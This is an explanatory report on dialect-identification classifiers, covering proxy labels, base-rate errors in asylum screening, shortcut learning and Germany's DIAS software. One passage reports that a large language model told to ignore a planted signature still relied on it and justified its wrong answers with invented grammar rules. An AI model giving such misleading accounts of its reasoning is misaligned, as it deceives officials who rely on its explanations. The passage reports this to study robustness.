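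Later studies that needed a label for race took it from the same work. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) describes an attempt to remove race from a program's internal representation of a text. Its "race" labels were the Blodgett model's predictions with confidence above 80 percent. The paper acknowledges that labels made this way are closely tied to the language itself, which makes the data "an extreme case". *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) also treats predicted AAE as the protected attribute. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022), Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze say they use AAE "as a proxy for race" because they lack labelled data, and repeat that the two do not coincide. They counted a tweet as AAE when the classifier's confidence exceeded 50 percent.

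All three studies were designed to reduce or measure bias, and a proxy can be adequate for that. If a hate speech filter wrongly flags AAE, it harms people who write AAE, whatever their race. But the results concern a way of writing, so they don't show how the filter treats a Black author who writes standard English.

The proxy gets worse on other kinds of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the Blodgett classifier on web pages used to train language models. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the flagged texts. They found features of AAE in 44.7 percent of the texts with confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0 percent of those above 0.9. A stricter threshold would therefore have lowered the share of correct labels. Many of the wrongly flagged pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil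 Wayne.

Real features of AAE did not guarantee an AAE-speaking author either. In one version of the collection, the judges thought that 51 percent of the texts with such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The classifier had also flagged a text in Hawaiian Creole. The classifier was trained on tweets, so these figures don't show how well it works on Twitter.

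### Where country labels come from

People building Arabic datasets have also used location to label dialects. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) describes how the organisers of the NADI contest collected tweets from users who had stayed in one place for ten months, then labelled them with that place's country. Tweets by an Egyptian working in Kuwait would therefore be labelled Kuwaiti. When Abdul-Mageed and colleagues compared such labels with native speakers' judgments, Egyptians accepted the label for 71 of the 75 tweets from Egypt, but Tunisians accepted it for only 37 of the 75 from Tunisia.

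Other builders search for words they consider distinctive of one dialect. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) tested two such lists on sentences that native speakers had judged. Sixty sentences contained a supposedly Egyptian word from one of the lists. Egyptians accepted 36 of them, and just 21 were valid only in Egypt. One problem was the word *ḥadd*, which means "someone" in Egypt but "limit" in Modern Standard Arabic, so it also appears in sentences by Tunisians and Algerians.

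A country name can also hide the variety within the country. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026), a project to improve speech recognition, uses Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi, Saudi and Syrian Arabic to represent five regions. It warns that each country contains substantial regional and social variation.

Builders who use labels like these link dialect to country before anyone uses the classifier. The classifier learns which country people who write a certain way tend to post from, and it outputs that country's name. A user who reads "Tunisia" can't tell how much of the label came from dialect and how much from a phone's location.

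### When several answers are right

Most classifiers have to choose one label, and researchers count every other answer as an error. Keleg and Magdy asked how high a score such a test allows. If a sentence is valid in two dialects and its label is equally likely to be either, even a perfect classifier will match the label only half the time. In general,

Highest expected accuracy = S₁ + S₂/2 + S₃/3 + … + S_n/n

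where S₁ is the share of sentences valid in exactly one dialect, S₂ the share valid in exactly two, and so on. If 40 percent of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the limit is 60 + 20 = 80 percent.

A classifier trained on tweets from 18 countries scored 50.7 percent when tested on another collection. Native speakers of seven dialects then checked 490 sentences that, according to the labels, the classifier had wrongly assigned to their dialect. They accepted 325, or 66 percent, as valid. Palestinians accepted 59 of the 85 supposed errors for their dialect, and Syrians accepted 37 of 47. Counting these answers as correct raised the average F1 score for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72.

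Grouping countries into regions still leaves many sentences ambiguous. For their 2025 study, Keleg and colleagues extended the NADI 2024 judgments to 11 countries and analysed 978 dialectal sentences. Of these, 56 percent were valid in more than one of five regions, and 12 percent in all five. By the formula above, a program that had to choose one region per sentence could be expected to match the label at most about 69 percent of the time.

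Longer sentences do not solve the problem either. The number of countries where a sentence was valid correlated only weakly with its length (−0.28), and many sentences of 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries. The correlation with how far the sentence departed from Modern Standard Arabic was stronger (−0.52). This matters for official interviews, where people tend to speak formally and so closer to the standard.

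The alternative is multi-label classification, in which the program answers yes or no for each country separately. It can then return "Jordan, Palestine and Syria", or no country at all. Training examples for "no" are hard to find. Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, first tried using tweets from other countries. They showed an Egyptian judge 30 of the supposedly non-Egyptian tweets that were hardest for the Egyptian classifier to reject, and the judge accepted all 30 as possible Egyptian Arabic.

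Mekky and colleagues then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and a set of stricter classifiers to create new labels. A program trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.69 on 1,000 sentences judged for 11 countries, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system. In their ethics statement, they name profiling and surveillance as misuses they do not endorse.

These findings make low single-label scores look better, because many of the answers counted as errors were correct. They don't make the tools more useful for deciding where someone is from. If a sentence is equally natural in Amman and Damascus, a program that labels it "Syria" gives only one of the correct labels, and an official who treats that label as evidence against a Jordanian origin is mistaken. All these studies used short texts, so the overlap is probably smaller in a long recording.

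### How many flagged applicants told the truth

Suppose an asylum office runs a tool on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom claim a false origin. The tool is right 85 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so it flags 85 of the 100 false claims and 135 of the 900 true ones. Of the 220 applicants it flags, 61 percent told the truth.

An official who hears "85 percent accurate" may think that a flagged applicant has an 85 percent chance of having lied. The actual chance is 39 percent. Bayes' rule gives the general calculation, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

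P(false claim | flag) = P(flag | false claim) × P(false claim) / P(flag)

P(flag) covers both ways of getting flagged, so it is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.22. The answer is 0.085 / 0.22 ≈ 0.39.

The base rate, or how common false claims are among the people tested, has a large effect. The table shows the same tool at different base rates.

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flagged applicants who told the truth |
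|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 90% |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| 200 | 170 | 120 | 41% |
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 15% |

If the share of false claims is below 15 percent, the tool's error rate, most of the people it flags told the truth.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every truthful applicant has the same chance of a false flag. Someone from a border village or with a mixed history probably faces a higher one. The example also treats all false claims as equally easy to detect, although a person who grew up just across the border from the claimed place is harder to catch than one from another continent. Finally, it assumes that the office tests everybody. If officers test only people they already doubt, the base rate may be higher, provided that their doubts are well founded.

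The example also treats the base rate as known. An office can count the claims it rejects, but if it rejects them partly because of the tool, that count includes the tool's errors.

### How much evidence a dialect carries

Defenders of language analysis can rightly reply that the flag is still informative. It raised the probability of a false claim from 10 to 39 percent. Only 15 of the 780 people the tool did not flag had made a false claim, so passing the test lowered the probability to 2 percent.

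The likelihood ratio measures this strength without assuming a base rate. It is the probability of the result if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. For a flag it is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

Odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 5.7 ≈ 0.63

Odds of 0.63 to 1 are a probability of 39 percent, as before. An analyst can report only the likelihood ratio and let the person deciding the case, who may also have documents and testimony, estimate the odds before the test.

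Some features of speech have a much higher ratio than others. Egyptians say *miš* for "not" in phrases like "not hungry", but so do North Africans and people in the southern Levant. Hearing *miš*, even fifty times, therefore does little to distinguish an Egyptian from a Palestinian. If the speaker also says a hard g where most other Arabs say j, Matras considers the combination to make an Egyptian background highly probable. He criticises Verified for listing examples without explaining how they together support its conclusion.

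An analyst can multiply the ratios of two features only if the features occur independently among speakers of the same background. Features of city speech tend to occur together, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative the claim is tested against. According to Matras, Verified tested every Arabic speaker's claim to be Syrian against only the possibility that the person was Egyptian. For Kurdish speakers, the alternative was Iraq. One applicant said he was from Daraa, in southern Syria. He replaced the old q sound with a catch in the throat, which Verified attributed to Cairo, although it is nearly universal in Levantine cities too. The counter-analysis compared over a hundred of his phrases with recordings from Daraa and Cairo and found them much closer to those from Daraa. For "five minutes", he and the Daraa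 speaker said *xamas dagāyig*, while the Cairo speaker said *xamas dāʔyeʔ*. The tribunal ruled in his favour. The comparison is good evidence for Daraa over Cairo, but by itself it cannot distinguish Daraa from towns just across the Jordanian border.

The applicant's life story changes the ratio too. Matras gives the example of someone who was born in Syria to an Egyptian mother and moved to Egypt as a small child. Egyptian features in the applicant's speech are likely whether this story is true or the person is simply Egyptian. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the features give the official almost no evidence either way. An analyst who tests only whether the speech is Syrian or Egyptian would count them as evidence against the applicant.

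Speech can also expose a false claim of origin. Matras, who mostly worked for appellants, lists signs that a person is imitating a dialect. One speaker trying to sound as if they came from Afrin, in north-western Syria, said *yek û pênc* ("one and five") for fifteen, a mistake a native speaker would be very unlikely to make, since the local form is *deh û pênc* ("ten and five"). Several such signs together, with nothing in the person's history to explain them, make a strong case that the dialect is imitated.

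The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. In one appeal, the applicant's speech mixed Syrian and Egyptian features, and Verified had found Egypt only slightly more likely. The Home Office refused asylum. The tribunal required only a "reasonable degree of likelihood" that the claim was true, a lower standard than "more likely than not", and allowed the appeal. A flagged applicant in the 1,000-person example, with a 61 percent chance of telling the truth, would also meet that standard unless other evidence counted against them.

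## Misleading cues that classifiers learn from their training data

A classifier learns any cue in its training data that predicts the label, including cues unrelated to dialect, so a program that labels 85 percent of its test recordings correctly may owe part of that score to such cues. Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*, recount a 2014 finding that programs that told varieties of French apart with more than 95 percent accuracy relied on names and subject matter. The programs labeled a text as Cameroonian French if it mentioned "Cameroun".

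A misleading cue predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the dialect. If the test data come from the same source, the cue works there too and raises the score. But a classifier that identifies Cameroonian French by mentions of Cameroon can mislabel a Belgian who writes about the country.

### Voices

A classifier trained on speech recordings can learn to recognise speakers instead of dialects, because most people speak only one dialect natively and each dialect's recordings therefore come from different speakers. If ten Egyptians supply all the Egyptian clips, a network can label every one correctly by memorising ten voices, which may be easier than learning how Egyptians pronounce their consonants. Recruiting more speakers makes memorising harder, but training still does not specifically reward the network for relying on dialect.

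In *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification* (2025), Abdullah, Baas and colleagues tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned MMS, a speech model pre-trained on more than 1,000 languages, on ADI-5, the Al Jazeera collection with four regional dialects and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The model scored 75.94 percent on other Al Jazeera clips. They then gathered about 12 hours of speech from radio stations, TEDx talks, television dramas and theatre plays, and the same model averaged about 60 percent on it.

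Their remedy was voice conversion, which re-synthesises a recording so that a different person seems to be saying the same words. Their method needs no transcript and only about a minute of the target person's speech, which they took from Arabic audiobooks. They retrained the model on the original training clips plus converted copies. For comparison, they trained another model on copies altered by conventional means, such as added noise, echo or pitch shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

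| Training data | Al Jazeera | Radio | TEDx | Dramas | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.9 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| Originals and conventional alterations | 81.6 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 63.7 | 60.1 |
| Originals and one converted voice | 82.2 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| Originals and four converted voices | 85.3 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 70.5 |

With four voices, the average for the four unfamiliar sources rose to 80.7 percent. The conventional alterations produced a training set of the same size, but the average was only 70.8 percent, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

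To find out why conversion helped, the researchers trained two more models on converted speech alone and tested both on natural speech. The first was trained with the same twelve voices for all five varieties, so that a voice gave no information about the dialect. It scored 83.4 percent on Al Jazeera and 76.6 percent on the other sources. The second was trained with a different set of twelve voices for each variety. It scored only 27.3 percent on Al Jazeera and 24.3 percent on the other sources, when guessing would get about 20.

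The two models were trained on the same utterances in the same dialects, and the one that failed was trained on more voices in total. It failed because each voice in its training data used only one dialect. The experiment shows that when voices predict the label, a network can learn to recognize voices and learn almost nothing about dialect.

The experiment does not prove that ordinary classifiers are that bad. Twelve voices per dialect are much easier to memorise than the many speakers in real broadcasts, and the model trained on the original clips did far better than chance, so it must have learned more than voices. The experiment also does not isolate the voice completely. A converted clip probably takes on some of the audiobook's sound quality as well as the reader's voice, so part of the improvement on radio and theatre may come from evening out differences between microphones.

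A German study, *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion* (Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It used recordings of 574 people from 20 dialect groups who had all translated the same forty sentences into their dialect, so the topic could not reveal the dialect. No speaker appeared in both training and test data. Adding copies of the recordings converted to a single voice raised the F1 score for middle-aged speakers from 0.348 to 0.376, with similar gains for the young and the old. With all ages together, the score rose only from 0.404 to 0.412, which was not significantly better than with conventional alterations. The gain may have been small because the test and training recordings came from the same project. In the Arabic experiment, conversion to one voice likewise helped about half as much on Al Jazeera as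 on unfamiliar sources.

Some evidence also suggests that dialect classifiers do not learn voices. In *What does an End-to-End Dialect Identification Model Learn about Non-dialectal Information?*, Chowdhury, Ali and colleagues (2020) tested whether the internal values of a network trained on the 17 countries of ADI-17 could show that two English clips came from the same person. The error rate was between 22 and 30 percent, depending on the layer, compared with about 7 percent for a similar network trained to recognise speakers. The researchers concluded that the dialect network learns to disregard who is speaking. But a network can memorise the voices in its training data and still be poor at distinguishing new ones. The voice conversion experiment is better evidence because it changed the voices and measured the effect on the dialect labels.

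### Microphones and broadcasters

Chowdhury and colleagues found that the network kept information about the recording channel. A small classifier could tell satellite recordings from high-quality video using any one of the network's six layers, with an F1 score of about 0.9. The network could therefore have used the channel as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it did.

Sullivan and colleagues found a case in 2023 where a network probably learned a misleading cue. They had trained a classifier on YouTube clips from 17 countries. When they grouped its answers into regions, it reached an F1 of 80.4 out of 100 on the dialect clips from Al Jazeera. The 17 labels did not include Modern Standard Arabic, so the researchers added about 1,200 hours of it, mostly from broadcast television, and trained a new version, which scored 37.2 on the same clips.

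An Arabic dialect classifier may have learned to treat the sound of a broadcast as a sign of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), because its MSA training data came from television and its dialect data came from YouTube. It would then mislabel anyone speaking dialect on Al Jazeera. The classifier also made the opposite error. When a native speaker checked 100 YouTube clips, it had missed about 86 percent of those in MSA. The explanation accounts for both errors, but nobody has recorded the same speech on both channels to confirm it.

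Genre can matter as much as equipment. On television dramas, the F1 score of the original 17-country classifier fell from 92 to 0.91, both out of 100. That is worse than random guessing, so the classifier must have assigned nearly every clip to the wrong country. Actors in dramas argue, whisper and talk over music, which few people do in news interviews.

Work on other audio tasks suggests further cues to look for. *SEAM* (2026), on detecting scripted interview answers, lists microphones, room acoustics, loudness, audio compression and long silences as possible proxies for a label. In fake-speech detection, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) identifies non-speech segments as the main shortcut in standard datasets. Not every available cue becomes a shortcut, however. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring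 concepts* (2026) describes an experiment that paired five target sounds with misleading companions, such as birds with wind. The classifiers showed signs of relying on the companion in every pair except a dog and a clock.

### Topics and names

Classifiers trained on written text can learn to recognize topic instead of dialect. In the Portuguese collection that Sousa and colleagues assembled, the political speeches come from the European Parliament for Portugal and from the Senate for Brazil. The social media posts from Portugal are tweets chosen by location, while those from Brazil come from a hate speech dataset and a compilation of fake news from WhatsApp groups. A classifier could separate the two countries fairly well by learning what the texts are about.

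Sousa and colleagues had three linguists label 300 of the texts. Of the labels they agreed on for social media texts, 42 percent were "undetermined", meaning that the text had no features of either variety. If a program confidently assigns such texts to a country, the first explanation to consider is that it relied on their topic, although it may have detected statistical differences that people overlook. The researchers also masked names and topical words in the training data. Moderate masking improved the results slightly, but heavy masking made them worse, probably because it also removed words that differ between the varieties.

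Găman, Domingues and colleagues (*FreCDo*, 2022) tried to remove these cues from French news. They masked names and collected the training and test articles from different websites with different search terms (war and Ukraine for training, global warming and Covid for testing). Their best system identified the country (Belgium, Canada, France or Switzerland) for 56 percent of the test passages, compared with 41 percent for always choosing the most common label. It had learned some real differences, including *septante* and *nonante*, the Belgian and Swiss words for 70 and 90, but it also associated "francs" with Switzerland, since masking names does not hide a currency. Each country's training articles came from a single website, so the system could also have learned one newsroom's house style instead of the national variety.

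Researchers can measure how much each word contributes by deleting it. Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, borrowed this method from *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers* (2024) to examine a classifier of German-language social media posts. For each post that the classifier labelled correctly, they computed

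impact of a word = score with the word − score without it

and then listed the 100 words with the highest average impact for each region. On average, 14 percent were place names or similar references, such as "Zürich" and "Österreicher" (Austrian). Many others were real regionalisms, including the northern and central German verb *gucken*, "to look". Some reflected who used the app. *Jus*, the Austrian word for law as a subject of study, ranked high on a platform popular with students, and French words like *pourquoi* pointed to Switzerland because the data included posts from its French-speaking part.

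Roemling and colleagues wanted to know whether police could use such a classifier to work out where the writer of an anonymous text comes from. They think an expert could use the lists of words to check the result. This check matters because a ransom note that mentions Vienna could come from someone who has never lived there.

Large language models can rely on names even when a user tells them not to. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) studied the related task of identifying a writer's first language from an English essay. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of 96.5 when choosing between French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers then added a signature with a name and address typical of one of the other languages and told the model to ignore it. The score dropped to 24.6, about chance level.

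Masking names and places restored the score to 95.6. But masking did not help when the researchers replaced the signature with a stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar, because the remark contained no name to mask. The score was 31.0 without masking and 28.3 with it. The models' explanations did not mention the added text and often cited invented rules of grammar to support the wrong answer. An official who asked such a model to explain its answer could therefore receive a linguistic argument for a conclusion based on a surname.

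Classifiers do not always depend on names. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas, 2026) presents a classifier for the written varieties of Romansh, a language with about 40,000 speakers in eastern Switzerland. Masking names changed its accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The communities live close together and their media report the same events, so a place name is weak evidence of which variety the writer uses.

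### Spelling and formatting

The Romansh classifier learned other shortcuts. Letters with a dot underneath were among its strongest cues for two varieties, Puter and Vallader. The dots mark stress in a dictionary that supplied part of the training data, and nobody uses them in ordinary writing. For Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form, the top cue was the blank space, apparently because that variety had far more training examples than the others. When Model and colleagues restricted the features to remove these cues, overall performance fell.

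The classifier correctly identified 98.1 percent of broadcast transcripts and 90.7 percent of journalists' informal notes overall, but only 63.2 percent of the notes in Puter.

Spelling and word choice can also reflect editorial habits. Romania and Moldova share a literary standard, yet *MOROCO* (2019) reports 94 percent accuracy at telling their news texts apart. A follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Moldavian versus Romanian Dialect Identification* (2020), points to preferences such as *formațiune* rather than *partid* for a political party. Many of the sentences it examines would be correct in either country. Such preferences may be common among Moldovans in general or only among the few people who write for Moldovan news sites, but the classifier labels the text by country either way.

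### Age and sex

The people recorded for each dialect may also differ in age or sex. Chowdhury and colleagues could predict a speaker's sex from every layer of their network with an F1 of at least 0.96. In the German study, recordings clustered by age group as well as by speaker until the researchers applied voice conversion. If a project recorded mostly old men for one dialect and young women for another, a classifier could learn pitch and vocal ageing instead of pronunciation. It would then be more likely to mislabel a young woman who speaks the first dialect. Neither study tested whether this happens.

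A classifier's errors alone rarely show what caused them. *GigaSpeech 3* reports that its classifier confused Arabic varieties, especially in short clips, but the project could not establish whether the cause was the make-up of the training data, the way the network pools information or the similarity of the dialects.

### From shortcut to group harm

No published study appears to show that a shortcut in a dialect classifier has harmed an ethnic group, but it is easy to infer from these findings how one could.

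Suppose developers want to distinguish the dialects of two ethnic groups. They have equal numbers of clips from each, but a war keeps reporters out of the second group's region, so 90 percent of its clips are phone calls, compared with 10 percent of the first group's. A program that labels every phone call as the second group, and everything else as the first, will be 90 percent accurate on similar test data without analysing any speech. If a security agency then runs it on intercepted calls, it will label every caller as the second group. If the agency regards that group as suspect, all the callers from the first group will fall under suspicion too.

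Topic can work in the same way. If most texts from the second group are about the war, the program learns to treat words like "shelling" and "checkpoint" as signs of membership in that group. Someone from the first group who fled the same war would use those words too, and the program might assign them to the wrong group. Similarly, a classifier trained on the social media posts in the Portuguese collection could associate abusive language with Brazil. Anyone who then used it to count abusive posts by nationality would attribute some posts by Portuguese people to Brazilians. Sousa and colleagues do not report such an effect.

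Errors from shortcuts also tend to repeat. A second clip from the same phone has the same sound quality, so it is likely to get the same wrong label. An official could take the matching results as confirmation, although both come from the same irrelevant cue.

### Fixes and their dual-use cost

Adding training data helps only if the cue no longer predicts the label once the new data are included. In the work on fake speech, classifiers still relied on silence after being trained on combined collections. Trimming the silence ended that reliance but considerably lowered overall performance.

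Another approach is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover an unwanted trait, such as the speaker's identity, and the main network is trained to make that harder. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a program that predicts when listeners will say things like "mm-hm". A new classifier could still identify the speaker at 80 times the chance rate, and stronger suppression made the predictions worse. The same problem may arise with dialect, since the same sounds carry both a speaker's accent and voice.

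Accent recognisers often overfit to the speakers and recording channels in their training data, according to *Linguistic-Acoustic Similarity Based Accent Shift for Accent Recognition* (Shao, Yan and colleagues, 2022). To counter this, developers can direct the model towards pronunciation. The paper's system receives the words of a recording along with the audio and measures how each word's sound relates to its text. It can then learn, for example, that Indian speakers of English often begin "the" with a d. Adding this comparison of sound and text raised accuracy on the test set from 67.7 to 75.6 percent.

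Uluslu and colleagues tried something similar for text. They used separate prompts to analyze an essay's grammar, vocabulary and idioms, and a final prompt to guess the writer's first language from those reports alone. With Llama-3.3-70B, the F1 score stayed between 73 and 75 whatever misleading text they added. That is well below 96.5, but they suspect the higher score overstated the model's ability because learners' essays often mention the writer's own country.

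Some fixes introduce new errors. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a thesis on New Zealand English, reports that a widely used name recogniser mistook many Māori words for the names of companies and institutions. Masking those words would remove some of the vocabulary that distinguishes New Zealand English. *EZ-Ar-VC* (2026) found that several open-source voice converters handle spoken Arabic varieties poorly.

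When these fixes work, they also make the classifier a better profiling tool. Abdullah and colleagues raised accuracy on unfamiliar recordings by about 20 percentage points and released the model publicly. They built it to help collect data for speech technology in Arabic dialects, but a police force could also download it.

*EZ-Ar-VC* presents its voice converter as a way to anonymise Arabic speakers. If the converter preserves the dialect, as it must to sound natural, a classifier trained on converted voices could probably still identify that dialect. This would reveal the speaker's likely origin even if their identity stayed hidden.

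It is now less clear how much good a robust classifier does in return. In their report on the 2026 NADI contest, Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could serve surveillance. They were also surprised that no team used dialect identification in the task of transcribing mixed-dialect speech. General speech recognisers may be making it unnecessary. *GigaSpeech 3* offers some evidence that labels still help, since its recogniser got 23.6 percent of words wrong with the correct dialect labels and 25.5 percent with predicted ones. But the project did not test a recogniser without labels.

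## Automatic dialect recognition in asylum procedures

An asylum seeker without a passport may have little evidence of where they come from apart from their own account and the way they speak. European immigration offices began analysing applicants' speech in the mid-1990s, and in most countries human experts still do all of this work. Germany's asylum office has used software since 2017, and as of June 2026 it was the only one in Europe to do so.

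### Human language analysis

The *Study on Language Assessment for Determination of Origin* (2022), which the consultancy ICF wrote for the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), reports that eight European countries were using language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) in 2022: Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. Some used it in 10 to 30 percent of asylum applications and others in only 1 or 2 percent. Belgium, Ireland and Malta had stopped using it, mainly because of the cost.

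An official usually orders an analysis when an applicant has no reliable documents or tells an inconsistent story. In Sweden, applicants can also ask for one to support their claim. The applicant talks for 15 to 60 minutes, usually about something unrelated to the asylum case, such as a hobby or a picture. Analysts work for the immigration office, universities, or private firms such as Sprakab and Verified. Matras disputed these two firms' reports in British appeals. A quick check, called a language indication, either supports the claimed origin or suggests that the case needs a closer look. A full language analysis takes longer and produces a report that can serve as evidence in court.

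Researchers know little about how often the experts are right. In *Shifting the Burden*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Hoskin (2022) found remarkably little experimental work directly on this question and ran several experiments to help fill the gap. In the Arabic experiments, listeners heard different people tell the same short story and judged how likely each accent was to be Syrian. Syrians with no training in linguistics recognised Syrian speakers significantly more accurately than untrained Arabic speakers from other countries did.

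This result suggests that an analyst should know the variety in question as well as being a native speaker of the language. That is a reason to worry about Sprakab's use of a consultant from Armenia to judge Syrian Kurdish. But recognising an accent in an experiment is easier than judging a real case, where the applicant may have lived in several countries or be imitating a dialect.

Hoskin's larger aim was a new test in which applicants would listen to recordings and pick out the speakers of the dialect they claim as their own. Such a test is hard to score because listeners who make very different mistakes can get the same total. Hoskin compares two possible results, each with 12 correct answers out of 22. One listener correctly accepts nine of the ten genuine speakers but correctly rejects only three of the twelve others. The other correctly accepts three genuine speakers and correctly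 rejects nine of the others. In total, the first accepts 18 of the 22 recordings and the second accepts six. The accuracy figures for Germany's software are also overall scores, so they don't show how often it makes each kind of mistake.

### How DIAS works

The German software, DIAS (*Dialektidentifizierungsassistent*), belongs to the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF). When the office tested accent recognition in Bamberg in 2017, it had used human language analyses since 1998, according to the parliamentary paper *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The software had produced 1,200 usable analyses by October 2017, and a later Deutscher Bundestag paper mentions plans for nationwide use from April 2018.

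In *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, Manzotti links the introduction of DIAS to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. The case put the office under pressure to check identities more thoroughly, although distinguishing a German from a Syrian doesn't require a dialect classifier.

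Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes how BAMF uses DIAS for applicants over 14 who have no identity documents, or whose documents look forged or improperly obtained, if they speak one of the languages it covers. When they apply, an officer dials an internal number and asks them to describe a picture over the phone in their mother tongue, which takes two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with a statistical model of each dialect and produces a report with percentages, for example 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi (North African).

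BAMF confirmed in *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), its reply to a freedom of information request, that no linguist checks this result. The report goes into the applicant's file, and the interviewing officer uses it to prepare questions about the applicant's origin. If doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can order an expert analysis of a new recording of about 30 minutes. It does so only in exceptional cases and keeps no count of them.

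According to Beck, DIAS analyses a recording using i-vectors, statistics on how often different sounds occur, and sentence structure. The first two resemble the methods that researchers used for Arabic before neural networks outperformed them, so better methods are probably available.

BAMF licenses the underlying software, Nuance Speech Suite, and supplies the recordings used to train it. *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German federal government's August 2022 reply to questions from members of parliament, gives the number of recordings.

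| Language or dialect group | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Farsi (the Persian of Iran) | 1,759 |
| Dari (the Persian of Afghanistan) | 614 |

Most of the recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, and a small part came from Clickworker, a company that pays people for small online tasks. BAMF also trained the Arabic models on its own anonymised samples. The government named both suppliers in 2022, so *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) is too strong in stating that Germany has not disclosed where most of the databases come from, apart from a Levantine one. But the government did not give the speakers' home towns, ages or first languages, so outsiders can't tell whether the 6,680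 Levantine recordings include anyone from a village in southern Syria.

The supplier added models of 19 other languages, from Bulgarian to Vietnamese, to help the software tell the target languages from everything else. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) quotes Nicolas Chevreux, a legal adviser to mostly Afghan asylum seekers, who had seen reports that listed languages such as Vietnamese and called this a gross error. The added models may explain these results. Chevreux is right if Vietnamese had the largest share, but a share of only a few percent may be what was left over after the software divided its score among the available models.

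### How accurate it is

The German government publishes a "recognition rate", the share of test recordings that DIAS labels correctly. Its latest parliamentary reply with figures for DIAS appears to be *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from November 2023. The table draws on the two replies and later reports.

| Period | Languages | Recognition rate | Source |
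|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Arabic dialects | about 80% | Bundesregierung, 2022 |
| 2022 | Arabic dialects | about 85% | Bundesregierung, 2022 |
| 2022 | Dari and Farsi | 73.07% | Bundesregierung, 2022 |
| 2022 | Pashto | 77.7% | Bundesregierung, 2022 |
| 2023 | Arabic dialects | about 87% | Bundesregierung, 2023 |
| 2024 | Dialects overall | 86% | Mrkaja |
| 2026 | Dialects overall | up to 85% | Verfassungsblog |

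Manzotti gives 75 percent for languages other than Arabic in 2022, roughly the average of the two rates in the table. The improvement on Arabic followed new rounds of training in 2021 and 2023. It isn't clear why the latest figure is lower than the 2023 figure.

The government has not broken down the Arabic rate by dialect, even when members of parliament asked it to. The 87 percent average could combine 95 percent for Levantine speakers with a much lower rate for Iraqis, for whom BAMF had the fewest Arabic training recordings. The government also has not described the test recordings. Classifiers can do far worse on unfamiliar recordings, as the 2026 NADI contest showed, so the reported rate may be too high if BAMF tests DIAS on recordings from the collections it bought rather than on real applicants.

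The best evidence in favour of DIAS comes from Tobias Bocklet of the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, who has been involved in the project since late 2023. Mrkaja reports that Bocklet told a BAMF event in June 2024 that DIAS identified 86 percent of dialects correctly, compared with just under 77 percent for human experts. If both judged the same short recordings, this is a good reason to prefer software for quick checks. It would not show that software is better than a full analysis, in which an expert has up to an hour of speech and can compare it with the applicant's life story.

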